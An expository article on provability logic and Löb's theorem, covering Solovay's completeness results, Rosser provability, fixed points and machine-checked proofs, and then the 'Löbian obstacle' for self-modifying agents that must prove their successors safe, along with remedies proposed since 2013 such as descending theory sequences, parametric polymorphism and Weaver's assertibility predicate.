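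Solovay also proved that a modal formula is true under every reading exactly when GLS proves it. For instance, □□P → □P means that if PA proves that P is provable, then PA proves P. This is true for every P because PA is sound. GLS proves the formula, but GL does not, because it fails in a model with an arrow from world 1 to world 0 and P false at world 0. In that model, □□P is true at world 1 but □P is false.

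GL describes what PA proves about its own provability, while GLS describes what is true about it. Saitou and Noguchi verify that GLS proves A exactly when GL proves A from the instances □B → B for which □B occurs in A. Each formula therefore needs only a finite number of soundness claims, which we can read off from the formula.

### In what sense the axiom is a law

"P or not P" is true whatever P means, as long as "or" and "not" keep their meanings. Löb's axiom is equally general if □ also keeps its meaning. PA proves it for every sentence P, and the proof does not depend on what P is about. By Solovay's theorem, every other principle this general follows from Löb's axiom and the axioms and rules of K. This is a good reason to call Löb's axiom a logical law of provability. However, it fails in the one-world countermodel, which is as good a reason not to call it a tautology.

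The law also holds for systems other than PA. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) states that Solovay's proof adapts to any system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and is Σ₁-sound, meaning it never falsely proves that some number passes a mechanical test. Set theory proves many arithmetical sentences that PA does not, but if it is Σ₁-sound, it has the same provability logic.

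Löb's axiom still holds for systems that prove falsehoods, although other laws change. Saitou and Noguchi verify a theorem of Lev Beklemishev's that classifies the modal principles true of a system's provability. These principles always include those of GL. If the system is sound, they form GLS. If it is Σ₁-sound but proves some other falsehood, they form a weaker logic that includes the system's consistency but not □P → P for every P. If it is not Σ₁-sound, the logic depends on whether the system proves □⊥, □□⊥ or some longer formula of this kind.

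*A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* says GL captures "all relevant properties of formal provability". That is too strong unless "relevant" means expressible with propositional letters, connectives and □. The modal language cannot express the length of a proof or whether one proof comes before another, and Rosser's definition of provability depends on the order of proofs.

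### Self-reference inside GL

The diagonal lemma produces self-referential sentences in arithmetic. GL has no codes for formulas and no diagonal lemma, but it has its own theorem about self-reference, due to Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin. Kumasaka and Kurahashi (2026) state it in *Fixed points in abstract provability structures*: if every occurrence of P in a formula A(P) is inside a □, then there is a formula B, not containing P, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Claudio Bernardi proved that B is unique up to provable equivalence in GL.

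| Condition on P | Formula B | Consequence for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| P ↔ ¬□P | ¬□⊥ | Gödel's sentence is equivalent to PA's consistency |
| P ↔ □P | ⊥ → ⊥ | Every Henkin sentence is provable |
| P ↔ □¬P | □⊥ | A sentence equivalent to its own refutability is equivalent to PA's inconsistency |
| P ↔ (□P → Q) | □Q → Q | Löb's sentence L, for a given Q, is equivalent to the hypothesis of his theorem |

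We can find these formulas by working up from the dead ends of a model. An example is Gödel's condition, P ↔ ¬□P, on the three-world chain. World 0 is a dead end, so □P is true there and P must be false. Worlds 1 and 2 have access to world 0, where P is false, so □P is false at both and P must be true. P is therefore false at the dead end and true elsewhere, just like ¬□⊥. The method always gives one answer because P occurs only inside a □, so its truth at a world depends only on worlds we have already dealt with.

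The theorem fails without the requirement that P be inside a □. The condition P ↔ ¬P has no solution, while every formula satisfies P ↔ P. The condition P ↔ P is the analogue of "This sentence is true", to which we could assign either truth value. The □ in P ↔ □P is enough to determine the answer to Henkin's question, which had looked just as open.

The table also shows that none of these sentences needs to refer to itself to have its content. Gödel's sentence is equivalent in PA to a consistency statement that involves no diagonal construction. Self-reference is a way to find such sentences and prove things about them.

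### How Rosser provability escapes the law

Solovay's theorem is about the standard formula Prov. Löb's theorem fails for Rosser's formula, written R(P), which picks out the same sentences but counts a proof of P only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬P.

R satisfies D1. If PA proves P, some number k codes a proof of P. Since PA is consistent, no number below k codes a proof of ¬P, and PA can prove this one number at a time. So PA proves R(P).

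If PA proves ¬P, then PA also proves ¬R(P), a property that Prov lacks. Let k now be the code of a proof of ¬P. PA proves that no number up to k codes a proof of P, and a proof of P with a larger code doesn't count because the proof of ¬P has a smaller one. When P is 0 = 1, this property gives the earlier counterexample to Löb's theorem, R(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

The twelve-line proof must therefore fail for R. The diagonal lemma and D1 still hold, so D2 or D3 must fail, and either plausibly could. D2, for example, would require us to combine proofs of P → Q and P into a proof of Q, but this proof may have a larger code than some proof of ¬Q, in which case it counts for Prov but not for R.

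Kurahashi describes what remains of provability logic if we allow such formulas. The modal principles that hold for every formula satisfying D1 are just the tautologies and what follows from them by modus ponens and necessitation. Considering only Rosser formulas adds just the rule that from ¬A we may infer ¬□A. Löb's axiom is therefore a law of provability only if we require more of a provability formula than the right extension.

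### Löb's theorem with a weaker D3

D2 and D3 are sufficient for Löb's theorem, but Kurahashi proved in 2025 that a weaker condition can replace D3. D3 is the condition that □A implies □□A for every sentence A. The theorem still holds if, for some fixed numbers m > n ≥ 1, n boxes in front of a sentence always imply m boxes.

Suppose, for example, that we have D1, D2 and □P → □□□P, but not D3. Löb's original sentence L no longer works, because his proof needs □L → □□L. We can instead use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence M such that PA proves

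M ↔ ((□M and □□M) → P).

Assume □M and □□M. The weakened condition gives □□□M. Thus M, □M and □□M are all provable, and together they imply P, so D2 gives □P. By the hypothesis □P → P, we get P. So □M and □□M together imply P, which is what M states, and PA therefore proves M. Applying D1 twice gives □M and then □□M, and P follows.

The formalized version, □(□P → P) → □P, does not generally hold after this change. The derivation of □P → □□P in GL used only D1, D2 and Löb's axiom, so any formula that satisfies all three also satisfies D3. Kurahashi had previously shown that, given D2, the condition □P → □□□P is equivalent to a weaker axiom, □(□□P → P) → □P.

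The difference appears in a model whose only arrows go from x to y and from y to z. No path has three arrows, so □P → □□□P is true everywhere in the model. The weaker axiom also holds. For example, □□P is true at y because no path of two arrows starts there, so □□P → P is true at y only if P is. But Löb's axiom fails at x when P is false at y and z, because the arrows are not transitive.

Löb's theorem and its formalized version are different results, because a system can satisfy the rule "if □P → P is provable, so is P" without proving that it does. Kurahashi leaves open which formalized version corresponds to the more general conditions that start from more than one box.

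Gödel's second theorem requires still weaker assumptions. To show that ¬□⊥ is unprovable, Kurahashi keeps D3 but replaces D2 with two weaker requirements: if P and Q are provably equivalent, then so are □P and □Q; and □P and □Q together imply □(P and Q).

### Doing without arithmetic

Some recent work removes even connectives such as negation and implication. Beklemishev and Daniyar Shamkanov introduced abstract provability structures, which consist of elements, an ordering that represents derivability, and two operations that represent provability and refutability. If some element is equal to its own refutability, a version of Gödel's second theorem follows. They also found that such an element is not enough to guarantee this result in a more general setting without contraction, one of the rules that Priest considered giving up.

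Kumasaka and Kurahashi use these structures to ask whether Löb's theorem and the existence of self-referential sentences are two forms of the same fact. The diagonal lemma leads to Löb's theorem in PA, and Löb's axiom leads to the fixed-point theorem in GL, which suggests that they are. In structures that also have an operation for "and" and a counterpart of D2, a sufficiently general assumption about fixed points implies Löb's theorem. But Kumasaka and Kurahashi also construct a structure in which Löb's theorem holds and no expression that applies refutability an odd number of times has a fixed point, so there is no counterpart of Gödel's sentence. Löb's theorem can therefore hold without the sentences normally used to prove it, and the fixed-point theorem for GL must depend on more than Löb's axiom.

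Ikeda (2026), in *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories*, derives Löb's theorem using category theory, which studies objects through the maps between them. The thesis simplifies a framework from Sridhar Ramesh's 2023 dissertation, whose basic assumption is that a structure contains a version of itself, as PA contains a description of PA. Ikeda defines an abstract counterpart of Gödel's coding on a fibration, which is roughly a family of categories that varies over another category. This gives a generalized diagonal lemma, and applying the lemma twice gives Löb's theorem. The same argument, carried out inside the structure, gives a counterpart of Löb's axiom. Earlier categorical models often had the theorem built into their definitions, so Ikeda's derivation is better evidence that the theorem comes from a system's ability to represent itself rather than from the details of numbering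 formulas.

The framework also covers guarded recursion, a method of programming in which a definition may refer to its own result only after a delay. If □A means that a value of type A will be available one step later, guarded recursion obeys a stronger law:

(□A → A) → A.

This is the formula that Yudkowsky's exercise mistakenly derived for PA. It is correct here because guarded recursion also has A → □A, meaning that whatever is available now is still available later. Given □A → A, this principle yields □(□A → A), Löb's axiom then yields □A, and A follows.

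PA does not have the principle A → □A, since a true sentence may be unprovable. Classical logic would also make the principle trivial. When A is ⊥, the stronger law becomes ¬¬□⊥, which classically implies □⊥. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* studies A → □A together with an intuitionistic version of GL, which does not allow that inference.

*Infinitary provability logic* (2026) extends the language to infinitely long formulas. Löb's axiom still holds for provability in the set theories it covers, by essentially the same proof as for arithmetic.

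### Constructive and machine-checked proofs

The algorithm mentioned earlier, which turns a proof of □P → P into a proof of P, comes from *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions*. The paper places the algorithm in a logic that distinguishes propositions, which are true or false, from problems, which have solutions. The solutions to the problem "Find a proof of P" are the PA proofs of P. A principle about problems counts as valid only if a single algorithm, given the code of any instance, solves that instance.

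The law of excluded middle fails this standard for problems, because no algorithm can tell from an arbitrary arithmetical formula whether the problem it describes has a solution. Löb's theorem meets the standard. The laws for propositions in this logic are exactly those of GL if we require PA to prove them, and exactly those of GLS if we only require them to be true, so the constructive reading adds an algorithm without changing the laws of □.

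Researchers have verified the theorem in several forms with proof checkers. According to Saitou and Noguchi, Bailitis verified it in Isabelle and in Rocq. The Isabelle version builds on Lawrence Paulson's formalization of Gödel's theorems, which codes formulas as finite sets instead of numbers. Saitou and Noguchi work in Lean and stay within arithmetic. They first prove Löb's theorem for any formula that satisfies D1 to D3, then check that the standard provability formula satisfies them. Their version covers every suitably axiomatized system that extends a fragment of PA in which induction is limited to formulas of the form "some number passes this mechanical test". The theorem therefore needs much less than full PA. To their knowledge, they also give the first machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem.

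Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein interpreted the theorem in terms of programs in *Löb's Theorem: A Functional Pearl of Dependently Typed Quining* (2016), and verified several versions of it in the proof checker Agda. They use the correspondence between proofs and programs, in which a proposition is a type of data and a proof of it is a program that produces data of that type. □P is the type of source code for programs of type P, and a proof of □P → P is a program that takes such source code and produces a result of type P.

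An interpreter for a type P takes the code of a program of type P and runs it to produce a value of that type. By Löb's theorem, a language that contains such an interpreter also contains a program of type P. The proof constructs that program like a quine, by giving the interpreter a description of the program being constructed.

Suppose every program in the language terminates, and the language has an interpreter for source code of every type. One of these types corresponds to ⊥ and contains no data. By Löb's theorem, some program would produce data of this type, which is impossible. Therefore, if every program in a language terminates and Löb's theorem holds for it, the language cannot contain an interpreter for all of its own programs.

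## The obstacle for agents that build their successors (2003–2013)

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Löb's theorem matters for such a program when the new version will also act on proofs, because the program then has to reason about proofs it has not yet found in order to approve that version.

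### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two subroutines. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs in a formal system. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the machine's expected reward over the rest of its life. The code can contain a description of itself, since a program can print its own text.

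The search produces candidate rewrites and proofs about them. It ends when it proves a "target theorem", which states that switching to the candidate now has higher utility than continuing with the current program. The machine then runs the candidate, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The comparison also accounts for other rewrites the machine could find later if it continued. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that waiting for a better one would have been worse.

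Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the formal system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, a system with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent would prove that a search for a PA proof of 0 = 1 eventually succeeds. A machine rewarded for finding such a proof might rewrite itself into a program that searches forever. Schmidhuber's argument about the machine therefore has to assume that the target theorems are true. The machine does not have to prove that they are, because finding a proof of a target theorem is enough to trigger the switch.

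The machine itself may need the assumption if the candidate is another proof-searching program. Schmidhuber writes that a proof of a target theorem automatically shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects, so all "meta-levels" collapse into one. Such a proof must cover what the new program will do with proofs that do not exist yet.

Some rewrites avoid the difficulty. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that it should start pressing the lever immediately. The lever-pressing program doesn't search for proofs, and no other program can earn more than the maximum, so it doesn't matter whether any later proof is correct.

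Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. This case is less clear. If the faster searcher finds the same proofs, the machine only has to show that finding them sooner is better. But that depends on whether the resulting rewrites are improvements, which is again a question about unseen proofs.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. He thinks this should not worry us, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". But the work ten years later concerned rewrites that humans would readily accept.

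### The setting of 2013

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simpler form of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. An agent "tiles" if it approves building agents that share its goal and make decisions in much the same way, so that the pattern can repeat.

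In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing the draft, Yudkowsky (2013) explained why the agents rely on proof. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance that the goals survive a thousand rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a risk of this kind at every step. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, further rewrites add no significant new risk. Yudkowsky also expected the first self-modifications to happen inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for exact axioms to describe it.

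The basic setting has the following parts:

- The agent has a goal G, which an outcome either meets or does not.
- It reasons in a formal system T, which includes PA and a complete description of a deterministic environment.
- It performs an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves G.
- One available action is to build a successor that has the same goal, uses the same system and follows the same rule.

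Unlike the Gödel machine, this agent can take any action that provably achieves the goal, without comparing it with the alternatives. Building a successor must meet the same standard of proof as any other action, such as building a bridge. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes this as seeing future versions of oneself as an ordinary part of the environment.

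### Deriving the obstacle

Suppose an agent's goal is that a water tank never overflows. The inlet valve is closed, and the tank is safe while it stays closed. The agent may open the valve once, to one of ten settings, and the valve then stays there forever. Once the valve is open, the inflow varies from hour to hour by a known but complicated rule. Let S(b) be the sentence "with the valve at setting b, the tank never overflows".

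At setting 10 the tank overflows in the third hour, so T refutes S(10) by calculation. To establish that a setting is safe, an agent needs a general proof, because it cannot calculate the outcome for infinitely many hours.

The parent could look for one itself, or it could build a faster successor to do so. The successor will search for a T-proof of S(b) for some setting b, and open the valve to b if it finds one. Before building it, the parent must prove in T that the tank will never overflow if it does. With □ standing for provability in T, the obvious argument is:

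1. If the successor chooses b, then □S(b). The parent can prove this from the successor's source code, which allows it to choose b only after finding a T-proof of S(b).
2. If □S(b), then S(b).
3. Therefore, if the successor chooses b, then S(b).
4. Line 3 holds for each of the ten settings, so the tank never overflows if the successor opens the valve.
5. If the successor never opens the valve, the tank is safe anyway. So the tank never overflows.

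The gap is in line 2. The parent does not know which setting the successor will choose, so it must prove this line for each of the ten. Each case is an instance of T's soundness schema, which by Löb's theorem T proves only if it proves the corresponding S(b). The argument therefore works only if T proves that every setting is safe, in which case the parent could choose one at random.

The argument fails even for setting 10, which the parent has a proof will flood the tank. Since T refutes S(10), line 2 for this setting amounts to ¬□S(10), which T does not prove if it is consistent. So the parent cannot use this argument to rule out that the successor will find a proof that setting 10 is safe. The successor could find one only if T were inconsistent, but T does not prove its own consistency.

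Forbidding the successor to use setting 10 solves the problem only for that setting. The parent still needs line 2 for the other nine settings, and by Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for all nine only if T proves that all nine are safe.

This is the Löbian obstacle. An agent that acts on proofs in T cannot show in general that a successor using T will prove only truths. The successor may still be safe, because if T is sound, line 2 is true for every setting and the successor will never flood the tank. The abstract of the 2014 paper, as MIRI published it, describes the agent as unable to justify "even obviously safe rewrites".

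### Seen and unseen proofs

Suppose the successor sends the parent a proof that setting 4 is safe instead of touching the valve itself. The parent can check the proof line by line and, because both agents use the same axioms and rules, copy it into its own work. The parent has then proved S(4) itself. This is explicit reflection, which requires no general claim about T's soundness.

The parent could also simulate the successor. If the simulated successor finds a proof of S(4) and chooses setting 4, T can prove by calculation that the real successor will do the same, and the parent can use the proof as before. So T may well prove that building the successor is safe. But Löb's theorem rules out reaching this conclusion from the general principle that T-proofs can be relied on.

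Both methods have drawbacks. Simulating the successor repeats its entire search, which leaves little reason to build it. Checking a finished proof is usually much easier than finding it, so checking the successor's proofs can save a lot of work, but the parent must then approve every action before the successor takes it. That is impossible if the parent has rewritten itself into the successor and no longer exists.

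A parent has to decide whether to build its successor before the successor's proofs exist. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that a writer cannot foresee exactly what a character smarter than the writer would do. If the parent could foresee each of the successor's proofs, it could already find them itself. It therefore needs a reason to expect the successor to choose well without knowing what it will choose, and line 2 would have provided one.

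The 2013 rule already requires each new version to come with a proof of its safety, so insisting on one does not help. The difficulty is that a version's safety proof must also cover the successors the version will build, and therefore the safety proofs the version will accept.

### Weaker successors

The parent can complete the argument if the successor uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be the system T from the example. Suppose the successor looks for proofs in T₀, while the parent uses T₁, defined as T₀ + Con(T₀).

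If S(b) is false, the tank overflows at some particular hour, and T₀ can prove this by calculation. If T₀ also proved S(b), it would be inconsistent. T₁ can carry out this reasoning and has the consistency of T₀ as an axiom, so it proves "if T₀ proves S(b), then S(b)" for all ten settings, including setting 10. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns what a system proves about its own proofs. For goals more complicated than "this never happens", consistency may not be enough, and the parent may need the whole soundness schema for T₀.

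We say that one system trusts another if it proves every instance of the other's soundness schema. If U trusts T, then U proves everything that T proves, because it can verify any T-proof by calculation and then apply the schema. U also proves that T is consistent, which T cannot prove if it is consistent. So a consistent system can trust only strictly weaker ones. But a consistent system does not trust every weaker one. For example, PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent is stronger than PA but does not trust PA.

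The successor uses T₀, so it cannot repeat its parent's argument for a successor of its own that also uses T₀. We can postpone this problem by starting higher up in a sequence of systems built like Turing's. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can build one that uses T₉₉, and so on, but after a hundred generations the line reaches T₀. After that, it can continue only with even weaker systems, such as ones with only finitely many of PA's induction axioms.

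Starting with the union of all these systems, T_ω, does not solve the problem. An agent that uses T_ω can build a successor that uses Tₙ for any n, so it can allow for as many generations as it wants. But it has to choose a particular n, and each later successor must use a lower-numbered system, so the sequence eventually ends. Extending the sequence of systems through the ordinals doesn't help, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

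Each generation also loses theorems that it might need. Suppose that at setting 7 the inflow is only a trickle, except that it floods the tank in hour n if n codes a T₀-proof of 0 = 1. Setting 7 is safe if T₀ is consistent. An agent that uses T₁ can prove that setting 7 is safe, but its successor, which uses T₀, cannot. The example is contrived, but agents lose the ability to approve successors in the same way. Self-improvement is supposed to make each generation more capable, but here each generation has a weaker basis than the last for judging its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this descent but regarded them as only a partial solution.

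### Whether the setting asks too much

The successor can be the parent itself at a later time. Suppose the parent considers waiting until tomorrow and then opening the valve to whatever setting it has proved safe by then. If waiting counts as an action, the parent must first prove that waiting achieves the goal. Tomorrow's version of the parent uses the same system, so line 2 is missing again, and the parent cannot justify relying on its own future reasoning.

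In a later online post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers takes this as evidence that the problem is badly posed. No agent can prove from first principles that its reasoning fits the world. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling will draw false conclusions about some positions, even if its logic is faultless. Rogers compares this with David Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone does not justify our expectations about the future. People still rely on their reasoning all the time, and Rogers argues that a definition of trust under which an agent cannot trust itself must be a bad one.

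Rogers therefore proposes that an agent believe its logic is sound, but hold this belief outside the logic and revise it if experience goes against it. The agent would then accept a proof in that logic from any source, including a successor, for the same reason it accepts its own proofs. Rogers disputes only the relevance of Löb's theorem and the 2013 paper's mathematics to trust, not their correctness.

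A commenter on the post replied that if the belief affects what the agent does, the agent can be described as using a larger system, made up of the original logic and the belief that this logic is sound. The larger system includes the claim that the original logic is sound but not the claim that it is sound itself, so the same obstacle arises for the larger system. Rogers suggested that the parent and the successor could both hold the additional belief but accept only proofs in the original logic. The commenter answered that this either restricts the successor to a weaker logic than the parent's or, if the parent is under the same restriction, leaves the parent unable to prove that it should delegate.

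The commenter also pointed out that an agent has no trouble accepting a proof in front of it. The obstacle concerns proofs it has not seen. The commenter took trusting another agent to mean being willing to leave important tasks to it. An agent that cannot trust its own future self in this way has a defect, and redefining trust does not remove that defect. The commenter kept asking for a description of an agent that would behave differently, which Rogers hoped to give in a more formal post.

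The commenter later returned to the thread and partly withdrew the criticism, now thinking it had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. The original paper had said only that Löb's theorem seems at first to present an obstacle. The commenter still did not understand how Rogers's alternative was supposed to work.

Rogers is right that an agent can act well without proving that its logic is sound. The parent does so whenever it finds a proof of S(b) and opens the valve. The Gödel machine relies on this too, because it needs a proof to replace its program but not to keep running it. A designer could also waive the soundness proof for successors by permitting the agent to build anything that acts only on T-proofs. That would be enough for exact copies, but it replaces the agent's judgement with the designer's and doesn't help evaluate a successor that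 reasons in some new way. The objection therefore shows that the demand for proof is too strict, but not what should replace it.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's announcement doubted more broadly whether the setting has anything to do with real AI. One asked why it was a better model of a self-improving AI than the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and suggested that it might be one of ten billion equally plausible models. Yudkowsky agreed that a realistic AI would work very differently, but argued that anyone who cannot say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is confused about chess, and has no hope of designing a chess program that runs on limited power. A precise model also lets researchers say exactly what it leaves out. This one, for example, leaves out probabilistic reasoning. New information can lower a probability but never invalidates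 a proof, so an agent that reasons with probabilities needs a different criterion. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, still start from the logical setting and its obstacle, but study agents that maximize expected utility.

Another reader thought the problem hardly applied to humans, because we do not rewrite ourselves much. A reply in the same thread attributed the difficulty to an agent's reasoning about its own development, rather than to self-modification. A calculator changes its memory constantly and never meets the obstacle, and most AI designs avoid it because the agent does no such reasoning. An agent needs line 2 when it must justify a present choice by the quality of its later decisions, for example when it gathers information because it expects to decide better with it.

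## Attempts to let an agent trust its successor (2013–2026)

The parent in the valve example could not approve its successor because T does not prove its own soundness schema. The remedies since 2013 change the system the successor uses, the sentence the parent must prove, or the requirement for proof.

### Sequences of theories without a bottom

An agent that uses a consistent system can trust only successors that use strictly weaker ones, so a line of agents that starts at T₁₀₀ and steps down one system per generation eventually runs out of systems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper offers two ways around this limit. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes both as infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none has deductive power below a fixed level.

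One construction uses a sequence of systems D₀, D₁, D₂, … in which each trusts the next. Here PA stands in for everything the agents know about their environment. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory". The diagonal lemma lets us define all the systems at once:

Dₙ = PA plus, for every sentence P, the axiom ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁P → P),

where □ₙ₊₁P means that Dₙ₊₁ proves P. If set theory is consistent, PA can verify each ψ(n) by calculation. Dₙ then proves □ₙ₊₁P → P for every P, so it trusts Dₙ₊₁, which trusts Dₙ₊₂, and so on without end.

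These systems are consistent if set theory is. If set theory had a contradiction with code k, the extra axioms of Dₖ would hold trivially because ψ(k) would be false, and the systems before Dₖ would form an ordinary finite tower on top of PA. This reasoning can be carried out in set theory, so set theory with the added axiom "set theory is inconsistent" proves that D₀ is consistent. If D₀ were inconsistent, set theory would also prove that by calculation. Set theory would then refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem would make it inconsistent.

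But D₀ is not sound, and Löb's theorem shows why. Let I be the sentence "set theory is inconsistent", and let Z be "every Dₙ proves I".

1. PA proves that every Dₙ proves □ₙ₊₁I → I. If ψ(n) holds, Dₙ gets this from its axioms. If ψ(n) fails, some number up to n codes a contradiction in set theory, and Dₙ can check it and prove I directly.
2. Suppose PA proves Z. Every Dₙ contains PA, so it proves Z too, and in particular □ₙ₊₁I. By line 1 it then proves I. So Z is true.
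3. PA can carry out line 2, so PA ⊢ □Z → Z. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ Z.

PA is sound, so D₀ proves that set theory is inconsistent. Every other system in the sequence proves this too, even though the sequence continues forever only because set theory is consistent.

The same year, Fallenstein found a sound version in which the axiom of Dₙ is only "if ψ(n), then Dₙ₊₁ is consistent". As with T₁ and T₀, this is enough for the valve example but not for other kinds of goals, such as making something happen eventually.

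### One system with an unspecified number

The other construction, which its inventors call parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same system. In its simplest form, we add a constant κ to the language of PA and define a system T(κ) with the following extra axiom for every formula φ(x):

if κ > 0 and T(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

No axiom fixes the value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold because their condition is false, so everything T(κ) proves about κ is true of 0. This makes the axioms true when κ is 1, so the same theorems are also true of 1. By induction, every theorem of T(κ) is true no matter which natural number κ stands for.

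The agents also need a new goal, "the tank does not overflow in the next κ hours". Suppose the parent is considering a successor that will use the same rule to choose a setting in an hour. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor will have a proof that its setting is safe for κ hours, and by the new axiom the setting really is safe for κ − 1 hours from then. The valve stays closed for the first hour, so the tank will not overflow in the next κ hours. The parent can therefore approve the successor without knowing which setting it will choose. The successor can approve another in the same way, and no generation has a weaker system than the last.

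In exchange, the agents give up full trust in their own system. When a sentence P does not mention κ, T(κ) proves only that □P → P holds if κ > 0. It cannot prove that κ > 0, so the hypothesis of Löb's theorem is not met. The approach also requires the goal to make sense for κ steps at a time.

### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, also from 2013, shows what can go wrong when agents trust their successors too much. A line of agents, one for each day, has to make sure that one of them eventually presses a button. Any day will do. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and presses it otherwise. Suppose that each agent trusts the next agent's system. Today's agent can then argue as follows:

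1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If it leaves the button alone, it will have found a proof that a later agent will press it.
3. I trust that proof, so a later agent will press it.
4. In either case someone will press the button after today, so I can leave it alone.

Every agent finds the same argument, and nobody ever presses the button.

A commenter on the online post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the last step is invalid because the argument is an induction with no base case. If the line of agents must end, as it would in a finite universe, the last agent cannot pass the task on and has to press the button. The commenter therefore doubts that the paradox shows a problem that needs solving.

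The diagnosis is right about the missing base case, but agents who use the first version of D₀, D₁, D₂, … would make no logical error. Each step follows from their axioms. Those axioms also falsely imply that set theory is inconsistent and hence that the sequence of trusting systems ends, so the agents can prove there is a base case even though there isn't one. T(κ) avoids the paradox because "someone will press the button within κ days" is false when κ is 0, so no agent can prove it.

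The paradox also depends on a peculiar goal, which is fully achieved if the button is pressed after any finite delay and not achieved at all if it is never pressed. If each day's delay made the outcome even slightly worse, an agent that compared its options would have a reason to press the button now.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote his paper after taking part in a MIRI workshop in December 2013. He considers a machine M that reasons in a system S and may take some action once it has proved a sentence A. The lack of a soundness schema gets M into four kinds of trouble:

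- M builds an assistant to search for proofs in S. If the assistant reports a proof of A, M learns only □A.
- M finds a short argument that A has an astronomically long proof. It has proved □A, but it will never be able to write the proof of A out.
- A has the form "for every n, C(n)", and M proves that every C(n) has a proof. It may still be unable to prove A, as Artemov's consistency proofs illustrate.
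- M proves "A or □A". Either half seems to justify the action, but M cannot infer A.

A designer could handle the first two cases by letting M act on □A whenever it may act on A, but this does not help with the other two. M also cannot just delete every "it is provable that" from a sentence and act on what remains. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", but deleting the references to proof leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

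Weaver's solution uses a new predicate, As(P), which means that P is assertible, meaning there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. This is the everyday sense of proof that Priest wanted to describe. Weaver's axioms, set in intuitionistic logic, let us move As in and out of "and", "or" and "for every n", and apply modus ponens inside it. They also include a principle called capture, P → As(P), on the grounds that any justification should be recognizable as one. Unlike Priest, Weaver does not assume the reverse principle, As(P) → P, that whatever is assertible is true. He considers it suspect because it implies that all justifications are sound, including any that use the principle itself.

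We can test these choices on a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬As(L). If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. This contradiction proves ¬L. In classical logic ¬L would give As(L), but here it gives only ¬¬As(L). If we added As(P) → P for every P, then As(L) → L and ¬L would give ¬As(L), which is equivalent to L and so contradicts ¬L. With the law of excluded middle for As, we could prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

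Weaver adds As and its axioms to S, along with an axiom that all the other axioms are assertible. The enlarged system, S′, proves, as a single sentence, that every theorem of S′ is assertible. The proof goes through a derivation line by line, using the facts that the axioms are assertible and that modus ponens preserves assertibility. S′ also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

This is consistent with Löb's theorem, because S′ proves □P → As(P) rather than □P → P. The theorem also applies to As, since capture gives D1 and D3 and another axiom gives D2. S′ therefore proves As(P) → P only for sentences P that it already proves.

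To use assertibility, Weaver changes the rule for when M may act, so that if a sentence A permits an action, As(A) does too. A report that A has a proof is now enough, since □A implies As(A). If M proves that every C(n) has a proof, it can infer that every C(n) is assertible, and hence that "for every n, C(n)" is assertible. "A or □A" also implies As(A), since A implies As(A) by capture.

Whether M should act on As(A) depends on S. Weaver proves that if S is sound, S′ never proves As(A) for a false arithmetical sentence A. But if S is the earlier system N, which adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, then S′ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. M cannot tell from inside S′ whether S is sound. The designer supplies that assurance by building it into the rule for acting.

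Weaver acknowledges that this does not yet let M build a successor that acts on its own, because M would have to approve all of the successor's future judgements at once. One option is to let the successor search for proofs but not act on them. For successors that do act, he introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. Agent i may act if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that …". Trusting the next agent adds one layer of assertibility, which is the difference between κᵢ₊₁ and κᵢ.

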